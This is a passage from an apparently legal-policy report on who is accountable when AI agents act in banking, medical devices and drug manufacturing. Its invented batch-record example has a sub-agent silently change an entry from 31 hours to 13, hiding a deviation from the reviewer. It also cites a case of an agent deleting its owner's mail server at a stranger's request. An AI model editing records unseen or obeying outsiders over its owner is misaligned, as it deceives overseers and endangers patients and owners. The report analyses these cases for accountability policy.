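The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, under the MiFID II directive, cover that step in more detail. A person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm, and the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders in an emergency. When a firm reports a transaction to regulators, however, it identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and if it was an algorithm, the report gives a code for the algorithm in place of a trader's identity. The regulator then has to ask the firm which human authorised that algorithm, and the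 answer would be less informative if the algorithm were an agent that frequently revised its own strategy.

### Guidance on models that leaves out agents

US bank supervisors have also tried to control the models that banks use, such as those that estimate whether borrowers will repay. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance usually known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, including the names of the people responsible for developing and validating them. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people with enough independence to find a model's faults and enough influence to get them corrected. Effective challenge is close to meaningful human involvement, but it applies to the model before and during its use rather than to each decision.

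On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It still covers model development, validation, monitoring and governance, as well as vendor products. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it.

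Under this exclusion, if a bank's agent consults a conventional statistical model, the guidance covers the model but not the agent that chose to consult it and acted on the answer. The bank's inventory could list a validator for the model and nobody for the agent. Supervisors could still object to a reckless use of agents because banks have to operate safely, but there is no longer a shared description of good control. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) observes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the earlier guidance, and American Banker objects that the agencies have left bankers to sort out many of the concerns about agents on their own.

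A cautious bank can voluntarily apply the principles of SR 11-7 to agents. In April the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, so the exclusion may be temporary.

UK policy differs on both points. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 asks banks to give a Senior Manager overall responsibility for their model risk framework. UK regulators consider that it already applies to AI, according to a briefing by Addleshaw Goddard. A British bank therefore has a named person who can be asked about the controls on an agent, though the PRA wrote the statement before generative AI was in wide use.

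### Whether to rely on a human in the loop

Firms often promise that a "human in the loop" will check or approve what an AI system does. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, expressed doubts about this safeguard. They suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

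Their position fits the Senior Managers regime, which can hold an executive to account without requiring anyone to approve each transaction. It also fits the Mills Review's concern about people who only approve or observe. A clerk who approves hundreds of an agent's payments an hour puts her name on each record but probably exercises little judgement. If the bank treats her approval as its main safeguard, it may neglect limits and tests that would be more effective.

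A human may achieve little once a fast system has gone wrong. While the orders were going out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. They were experienced and had a strong incentive to stop the losses, but they did not yet know the cause.

Overall accountability often takes effect late. The PRA fined Abarca five years after TSB's customers lost access to their accounts. The prospect of a fine may make executives more careful, but somebody still has to be able to stop the system when it fails. According to a September post on Regulation Tomorrow (2026), firms that discussed advanced AI and cyber security with the FCA reported that human oversight remains critical, and their safeguards included human approval for higher-risk actions. These are the firms' own opinions, not measurements of how many errors their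 staff catch.

Human approval is most useful when actions are few and hard to undo, because the reviewer then has time to check each one and a reason to refuse. The savings bank could let its agent compare rates unattended but require a person to approve any transfer to a company the bank has not used before. That person would need more than the agent's assurance that the company is sound. TSB's directors were also a human check before an irreversible step, but their papers did not include the letter Abarca had relied on.

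## Medical device law: manufacturer, compliance person and clinician

Medical device law attaches responsibility to a product and the purpose it is supplied for, rather than to a job, as UK finance law does. Suppose a hospital buys software that examines chest scans for signs of a blood clot in the lung. The maker sells it for triage, so a flagged scan moves to the top of the radiologist's reading list. The maker is responsible for how well the software performs that triage. If a doctor sees the flag and prescribes a blood thinner without looking at the scan, she has made a clinical decision, which device law mostly leaves to other rules.

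### The manufacturer and its intended purpose

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Article 2(30) defines a manufacturer as a natural or legal person who makes or fully refurbishes a device, or has someone else design or make it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. The manufacturer's name must be on the label, so a hospital can easily tell who it is.

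The intended purpose depends on what the manufacturer writes on the label and in its instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. The manufacturer therefore largely sets the limits of its own responsibility. A company that sells a general office agent and never mentions medicine does not become a device manufacturer just because a nurse asks the agent about doses.

A manufacturer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it. If the manufacturer has not met its own obligations, Article 11(5) makes the representative jointly and severally liable with it for defective devices. A patient in Lyon injured by a Californian company's defective device could then claim the full amount from either the company or its EU representative. This doesn't help if the company denies that its AI agent is a device, because then it will not have appointed a representative.

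Under Article 16, an importer, distributor or anyone else takes on the manufacturer's obligations by doing one of the following:

- selling a device under its own name, unless it has agreed with the manufacturer that the label will identify the manufacturer as such;
- changing the intended purpose of a device already on the market or in use;
- modifying such a device in a way that may affect its compliance.

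The AI Act has a similar rule for deployers that become providers, but medical device law sets a lower threshold for modifications, since a change that might affect compliance is enough. Someone who adapts a device for an individual patient without changing its purpose is exempt.

### What the compliance person answers for

EU device law also requires a named human being. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745, Article 15* (2017), a manufacturer must have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance within its organisation. This person needs one year's experience in device regulation or quality management with a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science, or four years' experience without one. A micro or small enterprise may use someone from outside, who must be permanently and continuously at its disposal.

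The compliance person is responsible for ensuring that:

- the company properly checks that devices conform to the rules before it releases them;
- the technical documentation and the declaration of conformity exist and are up to date;
- the company monitors its devices after selling them;
- it reports serious incidents and safety corrections to the authorities;
- for a device in a clinical investigation, it issues a signed statement that the device meets the safety requirements, apart from the points under investigation.

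The manufacturer may not put the compliance person at a disadvantage for doing this work properly, whether or not she is an employee. Unlike a UK Senior Manager, who has reason to fear the regulator, she may have more to fear from her own boss if she objects to a profitable release. An express power to block the release would strengthen her protection, but the Regulation does not give her one.

The compliance person's name is easier to find than most of the names in this report. According to *Responsible persons*, a guide by the British standards body BSI, the manufacturer's registration must include her name, work address and contact details. Article 31 makes the registration data public, so a patient harmed after a false flag could look her up.

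But the patient would have found the compliance person, who never saw the scan. She is responsible for whether the company tested the triage software before release and whether it reported a pattern of false flags once it learned of one. She is not responsible for the decision to treat this patient. The Regulation leaves the delivery of medical care to national law, so the clinician's responsibility comes from professional licensing and negligence law.

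A delegation chain makes even the compliance person's duties harder. She can ensure that the company reports a serious incident only if the company learns of it. If a second agent ordered the drug, the order may be recorded under that agent in the hospital's records, and perhaps nobody will connect the patient's bleeding with the software that raised the flag.

### Top management in the United States

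US device rules focus more on the people who run the company. The Quality Management System Regulation, which replaced FDA's older quality rules on 2 February 2026, incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. The standard requires "top management", the person or group who directs the company at the highest level, to set a quality policy, provide resources, review the quality system at planned intervals, and document who has the responsibility and authority for work that affects quality.

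Top management must also appoint one member of management as its representative. This person must ensure that the company documents its quality processes, report to top management on how well they work, and promote awareness of the regulations. The role is close to that of the EU compliance person, but the standard doesn't require a degree or a set number of years' experience. The company doesn't have to publish the representative's name, though FDA inspectors can find it out. Inspectors can also now read the records of management reviews and internal audits, which the old rules generally kept from them.

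A manufacturer remains responsible for work it outsources and must validate software it uses in its quality system. It could therefore let an agent sort complaints about the triage software, but only after testing whether the agent recognises serious ones. If the manufacturer skipped that testing, executives who had the authority to prevent a violation could face prosecution under the *Park* doctrine, which covers devices as well as drugs and food.

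### When a clinician can check the reasoning

All of these duties depend on the software being a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition, and FDA revised its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor system.
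2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

FDA's guidance recommends that the maker describe the software's purpose, the data and methods behind it, and its validation results, and that the software flag missing patient information. FDA does not consider the fourth condition met when a decision is so urgent that the professional has no time for a review. The 2026 version is more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation. FDA will generally not enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and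 the software meets the other conditions.

This is unusual among the laws compared here because a human's ability to question the output helps determine whether the maker is regulated at all. But the condition concerns what the maker enables and intends, so the software can still be exempt even if a doctor who receives forty recommendations in an hour never opens the explanations. The maker then has none of a manufacturer's duties, and the doctor is the only person in the arrangement with a regulated duty towards the patient.

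Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, on the grounds that their makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is convincing for faults that only show up across thousands of cases, but less so for faults that depend on the individual patient. If the software recommends a drug without data on the patient's recent surgery, the doctor is much better placed than the company to notice the problem.

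The EU has no equivalent exemption. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally a device of at least class IIa, even if a doctor can check every step. An outside body must take part in assessing devices of that class or higher.

FDA is still deciding how to treat generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). Its framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation, supports the approach and says such devices range from information tools for patients to systems that can initiate clinical orders. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA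 plans to issue draft guidance in the coming year.

### A hospital connects two agents to a cleared device

Suppose the hospital now adds its own orchestrator, which sends every chest scan to the triage software. The software has FDA clearance for sale in the US and the CE marking that the EU requires. The orchestrator passes each flag to another company's agent, which orders a blood thinner. One flag is wrong, and the patient bleeds after receiving the drug.

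If the second agent had only moved the scan up the reading list, the hospital would have been using the triage software as its manufacturer intended. Because the agent ordered a drug, the hospital has arguably changed the software's intended purpose from triage to treatment, which in the EU would give it a manufacturer's obligations under Article 16.

By writing its departure from the instructions into software, the hospital has decided in advance what a flag is for, which is very close to giving a product a purpose. The hospital could reply that doctors often use devices in ways their makers did not intend, and nobody calls those doctors manufacturers. It could add that the Regulation mainly governs how devices reach the market and enter service, and that it has not changed the triage software's code. This is a reasonable defence of a radiologist who departs from the instructions for one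 patient, but it is weaker for a hospital whose software applies the departure to everybody who has a scan.

The combination may also be a new device that the hospital made for itself. Under Article 5(5), devices that a health institution makes and uses only internally are exempt from most of the Regulation, but not from the relevant safety and performance requirements. The hospital must, among other things, have a quality system, justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, and publish a declaration with its name and address, so a patient could identify it as the maker. But the exemption also covers Article 15, so the hospital doesn't need a compliance person for the combination.

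If a vendor had sold the hospital the whole arrangement, Article 22 would apply. A company that combines CE-marked devices within their intended purposes can usually market them as a system after checking that they work together. If the system includes a device without CE marking, or the combination does not suit the devices' original purposes, the whole system counts as a device in its own right, and the company that assembled it takes on a manufacturer's obligations. The vendor would then need a compliance person, though a small vendor could use someone outside the company.

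The definitions work least well if the orchestrator found the second agent by itself. The triage company can point to its label, and the second agent's seller can point to sales material that never mentions medicine. Nobody at the hospital chose the combination or wrote down a purpose for it. The hospital still has the weakest excuse, because it let the orchestrator have drugs ordered. Since the definition of a manufacturer assumes that someone intended the product, a regulator would have to argue from the hospital's earlier choices, but could probably hold it responsible for them.

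US law reaches a similar result for different reasons. The triage software could never have been exempt, because it analyses images. The second agent isn't exempt either, since it makes no recommendation to a professional. FDA's rules also cover remanufacturers, meaning anyone who does something to a finished device that significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use. The hospital may be a remanufacturer, though it would again object that it did nothing to the device itself.

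US hospitals can also cite federal law, which does not let FDA interfere when a health practitioner prescribes or administers a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. But an agent is not a practitioner, so this argument is hard to make for a treatment that no doctor chose.

The hospital might fix this by having the second agent draft the order and show a doctor the scan, the flag and its reasons, so that the doctor decides. But a suspected lung clot is the sort of emergency in which FDA doubts that a professional has time to review the basis for a recommendation, so the drafting agent would probably be a device too. Its maker would have a manufacturer's duties, and the doctor would be responsible for the order she approved.

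### The proposed EU revision

The EU may soon loosen the requirements for the compliance person. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (16 December 2025) would amend the device Regulation and its counterpart for laboratory tests. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), it would remove the detailed qualification requirements in Article 15 and let small and medium-sized firms outsource the role. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, adds in *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* that the proposal would ease the requirement for these firms to have such a person in place continuously.

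Losing the qualifications would probably matter less than losing continuous availability. A law degree and a year in regulatory affairs never guaranteed that someone could judge a diagnostic model. Manufacturers currently have at most 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 to report a death, so a compliance person whom a small firm can reach only occasionally might learn of a dangerous fault after the deadline.

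LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) explains that the proposal would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes further rules under the product law. The AI Act would therefore no longer directly require a hospital to assign a competent overseer to a diagnostic device, at least until device law contained a similar duty. The manufacturer and compliance person would remain, but neither works at the hospital.

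Manufacturers would follow one set of rules instead of two. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a press release from the association of German testing organisations, warned against the change as EU health ministers met at the end of September. The association's members earn money from testing products, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the concern about a gap in oversight is sound. The European Parliament's public health committee had a draft report by July, according to Pharma Deutschland's *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026). On 21 September, Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* still described the package as open to amendment. Article 15 applies in its original form until the EU adopts the package.

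### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI on real patients. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with the telehealth company Doctronic, published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement lets a "multi-agent AI system" renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system verifies the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects and other drugs, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. It may not change a dose or renew controlled substances, but the original list of approved drugs included apixaban, a blood thinner.

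The agreement reduces human review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor had to approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors would review every renewal after it reached the pharmacy. After that, they would review only 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later lengthened the first stage, so each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance.

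Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service, and patients keep all their legal remedies. According to the office's FAQ, participating companies must insure themselves against AI-related malpractice or set aside money for it, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Patients learn the company's name before they start, and every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, which the office says puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order".

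In the signed agreement, however, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only part in a renewal was to be the named prescriber, and who did not deal directly with the patient or another provider. According to the FAQ, the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched", and its list of contract changes omits this clause.

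The waiver is fair to the doctor, who could hardly have prevented a mistake in a request she never saw. It spares her from becoming a moral crumple zone, at least before the licensing division. But with the waiver, her name on the prescription does little to make anyone more careful. It does give pharmacists someone to call with questions, and an injured patient can still sue her. The agreement does not settle whether a court would find her negligent for lending her name to the system.

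In April 2026, eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason in April, but it no longer applies once the pilot moves to its second stage. In July, doctors were still reviewing all the renewals and the company expected to automate them fully soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot's original term ended in October, and the state had to make a new decision for it to continue.

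The early results therefore come from a supervised system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated the cases in which its system and the doctors disagreed as posing a minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system. These results give some indication of how often the software and doctors agree, but they don't show how much harm would occur if nobody checked first.

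Utah cannot waive federal device law. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell an Associated Press reporter whether they had sought FDA's permission. FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic would owe the management duties described above if its system were a regulated device, and a licensing board could discipline the system if it were a doctor. While FDA holds back and the state suspends some of its licensing rules, patients depend mainly on Utah's contract with the company and on their right to sue.

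In a newer pilot, Nolla Health began offering first prescriptions for acne creams, rather than renewals, in September 2026 (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The company says its system can only choose from preapproved treatments, and that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asks whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot started. For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. A patient may already be using the cream by the time of the review, so the doctor can tell her to stop but can no longer refuse the prescription.

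## One loan refusal and one batch record followed through the five definitions

This section uses two invented examples because no single decision comes under all five bodies of law. A refused loan comes under the GDPR, the AI Act and financial supervision. A production record for a drug sold inside an injector pen comes under FDA's records rules and medical device law. In both examples, one agent passes work to another, and a small mistake goes unnoticed.

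### The loan refusal

A bank offers small online loans in Ireland and the UK and runs both services on one system. An applicant in Cork asks for €8,000. She works mornings at a school and evenings at a hotel, and earns €2,300 a month in total. The bank refuses anyone who earns less than €2,000 a month.

| Step | Company | Permission | Record | Human contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve the orchestrator and set the income threshold | Bank | The head of lending's authority | Signed approval | Head of lending, a year earlier |
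| 2. Receive the application and request an income check | Bank | Lending policy | Bank's log | None |
| 3. Run the income check | Vendor | Contract with the bank | Vendor's log, with the answer also in the bank's | None |
| 4. Look up the applicant's wages | Data broker | Vendor's subscription | Broker's log | None |
| 5. Refuse the loan | Bank | Lending policy | Bank's log and an email to the applicant | None |

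The broker has records of the school job but not the hotel job, so its agent returns €1,400. The vendor's agent reports this as her income, and the orchestrator refuses the loan. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes this kind of compounding error, in which an agent receives incomplete data, treats it as complete and draws the wrong conclusion.

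The bank is the controller for the refusal. The AEPD advises firms to determine the other two companies' roles by asking what role each would have if no agent were involved. Under this test, the vendor is a processor because it does part of the bank's own task. The broker is normally a separate controller because it supplies data from its own records.

The refusal is serious and solely automated, so Article 22 applies to the bank. If the bank relies on contract or consent, someone must be able to reconsider the refusal when the applicant asks, but nobody was involved before it was issued. The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling probably doesn't make the broker the decision-maker, because the broker reported a wage rather than a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. The question would be closer if the broker's agent had estimated her income from her address and job title.

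The applicant knows the bank's name but may struggle to find out the broker's. The information should exist, since AEPD expects a controller to document every outside company involved and its role. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that such information seldom reaches the people affected. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 items in its corpus, but those people rarely received notice, a reference number for the agent's action or a way to challenge it. The paper points out that the person who needs a remedy is often not the person who gave the agent permission.

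Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply in December 2027, the bank will also be a deployer, and a provider if it built the orchestrator. It will have to assign an overseer, but she won't have to look at every refusal. She could reverse this one if something drew her attention to it, but probably nothing would, because a refusal for low income looks normal.

If the same thing happened to a customer in Leeds, the FCA would look for the Senior Manager responsible for lending, say the head of lending. She never saw the application, but she could have ruled a year earlier that wages from one employer do not prove an applicant's total income. The FCA would have to show that she failed to take reasonable steps by not doing so.

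### The batch record

An American company fills injector pens with a drug and sells them ready to use. FDA treats the drug and the pen together as a combination product, so the company must follow the drug manufacturing rules and parts of the device quality rules. The drug solution may wait no more than 24 hours before filling. For one batch, an operator enters a wait of 31 hours.

| Step | Company | Permission | Record | Human contact |
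|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold the solution and enter the time | Manufacturer | Operator's job | Entry under the operator's login | Operator |
| 2. Tell an agent to compile the batch record | Manufacturer | Approved procedure | Instruction under the production manager's login | Production manager |
| 3. Collect the entries and delegate the checking | Manufacturer | Agent's own account | Agent's log | None |
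| 4. Change "31" to "13" | Manufacturer | Editing rights passed on by the agent | Sub-agent's log only | None |
| 5. Review and sign the whole record | Manufacturer | Authority of the quality unit | Electronic signature | Quality reviewer |

The sub-agent changes the entry from 31 hours to 13 because recent batches all waited between 10 and 15 hours, so 31 looks like a typing mistake. It may well be one, but if the solution really waited 31 hours, the company should have investigated and perhaps destroyed the batch. The reviewer opens the 140-page record, sees 13 hours, and signs it.

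Her signature shows who approved the record. She could have refused to sign, but nothing in front of her gave her a reason to. The change to the record obscured earlier information. The eCFR's text of Part 11 prohibits this, but the prohibition is in the audit trail provision, which is not enforced.

eCFR's *Batch production and control records* (1978), a drug manufacturing rule, covers more people. It requires the record to identify whoever performed each significant step and whoever directly supervised or checked it. If automated equipment performed the step, the record must identify the person who checked it. Holding the solution is probably a significant step, but changing the record of it afterwards probably isn't. The company therefore doesn't have to name anyone who checked the sub-agent's work, even though the operator's name appears beside a figure he didn't enter.

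FDA faced a similar question when companies asked how to identify the "person" who performed a step that a computer had carried out. *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* (1982) says the rule was meant to ensure that someone or something had performed the step properly and that a record showed it. A validated program could satisfy the rule if the batch record included checks of the first step, the last step and any branching steps. FDA amended the rule in 2008, and the current text requires a human checker. Even under the older policy, the company should arguably have recorded the correction, since deciding whether an entry is a mistake looks like a branching step.

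Device law adds top management and its representative. They could have prevented agents from editing production records, but they knew nothing about this batch. In the EU, a prefilled single-use pen counts as a medicine, so the company wouldn't need a compliance person for it. It would need one if it made reusable pens and sold them without the drug.

### The four questions answered

| Decision and law | Does the definition pick out anyone? | Is it a human being? | Could that person affect the decision? | Can an outsider find out who it was? |
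|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan: GDPR Article 22 | Yes, the bank as controller | No, though a human must be available if the bank relies on contract or consent | Nobody could before the refusal; an employee could reverse it afterwards | The bank, yes; the employee, usually not |
| Loan: AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, the provider, the deployer and the overseer | The overseer is | Yes, if something prompts her to look | The firms, yes; the overseer, probably only a regulator |
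| Loan: UK Senior Managers regime | Yes, the head of lending | Yes | She set the rules but never saw the application | The regulator can; a customer can find her name but not whether she answers for the agent |
| Batch record: FDA records and drug manufacturing rules | Yes, the quality reviewer and the operator | Yes | The reviewer could refuse to sign but couldn't see the change; the operator had no say in it | An FDA inspector can; a patient can't |
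| Batch record: US device law | Yes, the manufacturer, top management and its representative | The managers are | They could restrict what agents do, but didn't know about this entry | Anyone can find the company; an inspector can find the managers |

Every law makes someone accountable, but never a human who clearly could have prevented the mistake with the information she had at the time.

These answers come from reading legal texts, so a regulator investigating either case might not identify the person who could be accountable under the law. The bank may never have assigned an overseer, or may have lost the signed approval. An inspector with three days at the factory may never open the sub-agent's log.

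### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose an employee at the bank looks at each refusal before it goes out. If she can see that the €1,400 came from one employer, and has the time and authority to ask the applicant about it, a human can affect the decision. Article 22 would then probably no longer apply, leaving the applicant with the AI Act's right to an explanation once that takes effect. If the employee sees only "income below threshold", her involvement merely gives the bank someone to blame, because she cannot judge whether the refusal is right.

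The batch record already has a reviewer, and a second person who read the same pages would miss the same change. If the record showed "31, changed to 13", the existing reviewer could ask the operator which figure was right. She could then affect the decision, and the company wouldn't need to hire anyone.

Now suppose the bank's orchestrator chooses an income checker from an online directory while the applicant waits. The bank is still the controller, but it can't have documented in advance the role of a company it hadn't heard of. An outsider can now trace the income figure to its source only if the orchestrator recorded enough information. The result may also be hard to reproduce. AEPD warns that a difference as small as a delayed response can lead an agent to take different steps, so if the applicant tried again, the orchestrator might pick a checker with a record of her hotel job and approve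 the loan.

Adding the new checker might also make it unclear who the provider is under the AI Act, if the addition counts as a substantial modification. The head of lending's position changes less, because the FCA could still ask why she let the orchestrator choose freely. At the factory, the quality reviewer still signs, but the company can't have tested a sub-agent that its orchestrator had not yet selected. Top management would have to explain why it allowed an untested agent to edit production records.

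If the manufacturer used a contractor's sub-agent to check its records, its own quality unit would still have to approve the result. FDA's *Private Label Skin Care Inc* (2025), a warning letter, states that a company's quality unit is responsible for approving or rejecting a contract manufacturer's products and services. The same principle presumably covers a contractor that only checks records. However, the original figure of 31 would now be on the contractor's server, where the reviewer may be unable to see it.

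The last agent in the loan chain already belongs to another company, so the reverse comparison is to move its work into the bank. If the bank ran the wage lookup itself, it would hold the log for that step, and an employee who reconsidered the refusal could see that the search had covered only one employer. The bank is the controller for the refusal in either case, but its employee would be much better able to correct the mistake with the lookup in-house.

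Removing the last agent's log would do the most damage in the factory case. The surviving record would appear to show that the operator entered 13 hours. The manufacturing rule would still identify a person, but the wrong one, and his main evidence to the contrary would be his own memory. If the broker's log disappeared in the loan case, the bank would still have to answer for the refusal, but nobody could establish whether the broker had no record of the applicant's hotel wages or the vendor's agent had dropped them.

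An existing log can also be inadequate. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records a second agent's request to an outside service but doesn't show that another agent started the task or that software selected the tool during the run. An investigator would know which agent acted last, but not on whose behalf.

### Three kinds of failure

Each decision still has a responsible firm under any of these changes. Most of the failures are in identifying a responsible person. Either nobody fits the definition, several people fit it, or someone fits it who could not have affected the outcome.

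A legal definition can fail to identify anyone because it describes a role that no human holds. Article 22 has this problem in the loan chain, at least until the applicant asks for a person to reconsider the refusal. The rule on automated steps has the same problem in the batch chain if correcting a record is not a significant step. If the bank fails to assign an overseer, that role is also empty, but the AI Act's definition is sound because the bank has broken the law and a regulator can penalise it.

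The definitions overlap for the batch record, so the operator, the production manager, the quality reviewer and top management all have some responsibility for it. Jenkins and colleagues see this as closer to the real difficulty with agents than a lack of regulation. They argue that duties already exist but belong to particular roles and sectors that do not match an agent's whole workflow.

Overlapping responsibility can help an injured person by giving them more parties to pursue. It is harmful when each party assumes that another is responsible, as the firms at Grenfell Tower did. In the batch record case, the operator relies on the quality unit to catch his typing mistakes, while the reviewer assumes that the figures she sees are the ones he typed. A written division of duties would help if it said who checks the changes that agents make.

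The quality reviewer is the clearest example of someone who fits a definition but could not have affected the outcome. She has the necessary authority and her signature is genuine, so an inspector who saw only the finished record would have no reason to suspect a problem. That makes this failure harder to detect than a role nobody fills. It is also unfair to her, because her employer could discipline her for approving a change it had hidden from her. The head of lending is in a stronger position, since she could foresee that some applicants have two jobs, even though she knew nothing about this applicant.

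### The responsibility gap and the reply to it

The argument that machines can leave nobody responsible is older than language models. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from control, one of the traditional conditions of blame. Under this condition, a responsible person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between actions.

Ordinary machines fit this principle well. A manual describes how the machine will behave, which gives the operator control over it. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

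A machine that learns while in use fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Such a lift learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that for some of their actions nobody is justly responsible. He adds that an autonomous agent acts out of its creator's sight, so the creator may not learn of a fault until much later.

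He does not see human review as an easy solution. He gives the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If every machine could have an expert to check it, he writes, nobody would need the machine. This claim is too strong for a bank, which may want software because it is cheaper or faster, even when staff are available. But it explains why a promise to review every decision often conflicts with the reason for using agents.

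Delegation strengthens the argument, because each company in the loan chain can say that it didn't know about the hotel job and couldn't predict what the others would do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues more generally that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over an agent's autonomous behaviour. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. But complete control is a demanding standard, and employers don't have it over their employees either. The mail server's owner could presumably have limited whose instructions the agent would follow.

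Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, give the argument a mathematical form. They measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two scores. One reflects how far it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other how far it forms beliefs independently of her. They then set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individual humans and agents:

- a participant is responsible only if it contributed to the outcome;
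- its responsibility does not exceed what it could foresee;
- at least one participant has a substantial share of responsibility for every type of outcome;
- the shares add up to the whole.

Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that, in their model, no scheme of this kind can meet all four conditions when humans and agents influence each other in a loop and autonomy passes a certain threshold. In a simplified example, if three participants could each foresee only a quarter of the risk, their shares of responsibility could add up to at most three-quarters, and nobody would be responsible for the remaining quarter.

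The theorem doesn't cover the current loan chain because no human takes part in a loop. It could apply if the bank added a reviewer who sent doubtful cases back to the orchestrator. Tibebu and Shemtaga confirmed their predictions on 3,000 simulated groups, but simulations can't show how many real firms have passed the threshold.

The law can also avoid the result by dropping one of the conditions. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, for example, a company can owe full compensation however little of the damage it foresaw. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite joint liability as a precedent for sharing responsibility. Their theorem is therefore a good argument against insisting on exact individual shares of blame, but it does not show that nobody can be accountable.

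The main reply to all these arguments is that a firm that chooses to deploy an agent always answers for it. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that, in the AEPD's view, the law attributes data processing to the controller or processor that deploys an agent, even if the agent handles the data. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a business that builds a language model into an agent is responsible when it acts on the model's answers, because it does not have to act on them, and that the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility.

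Matthias partly anticipated this in a footnote, where he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there might have been no safe lift to choose instead. The bank can't make that argument, because its staff could have checked incomes, as bank staff did for decades.

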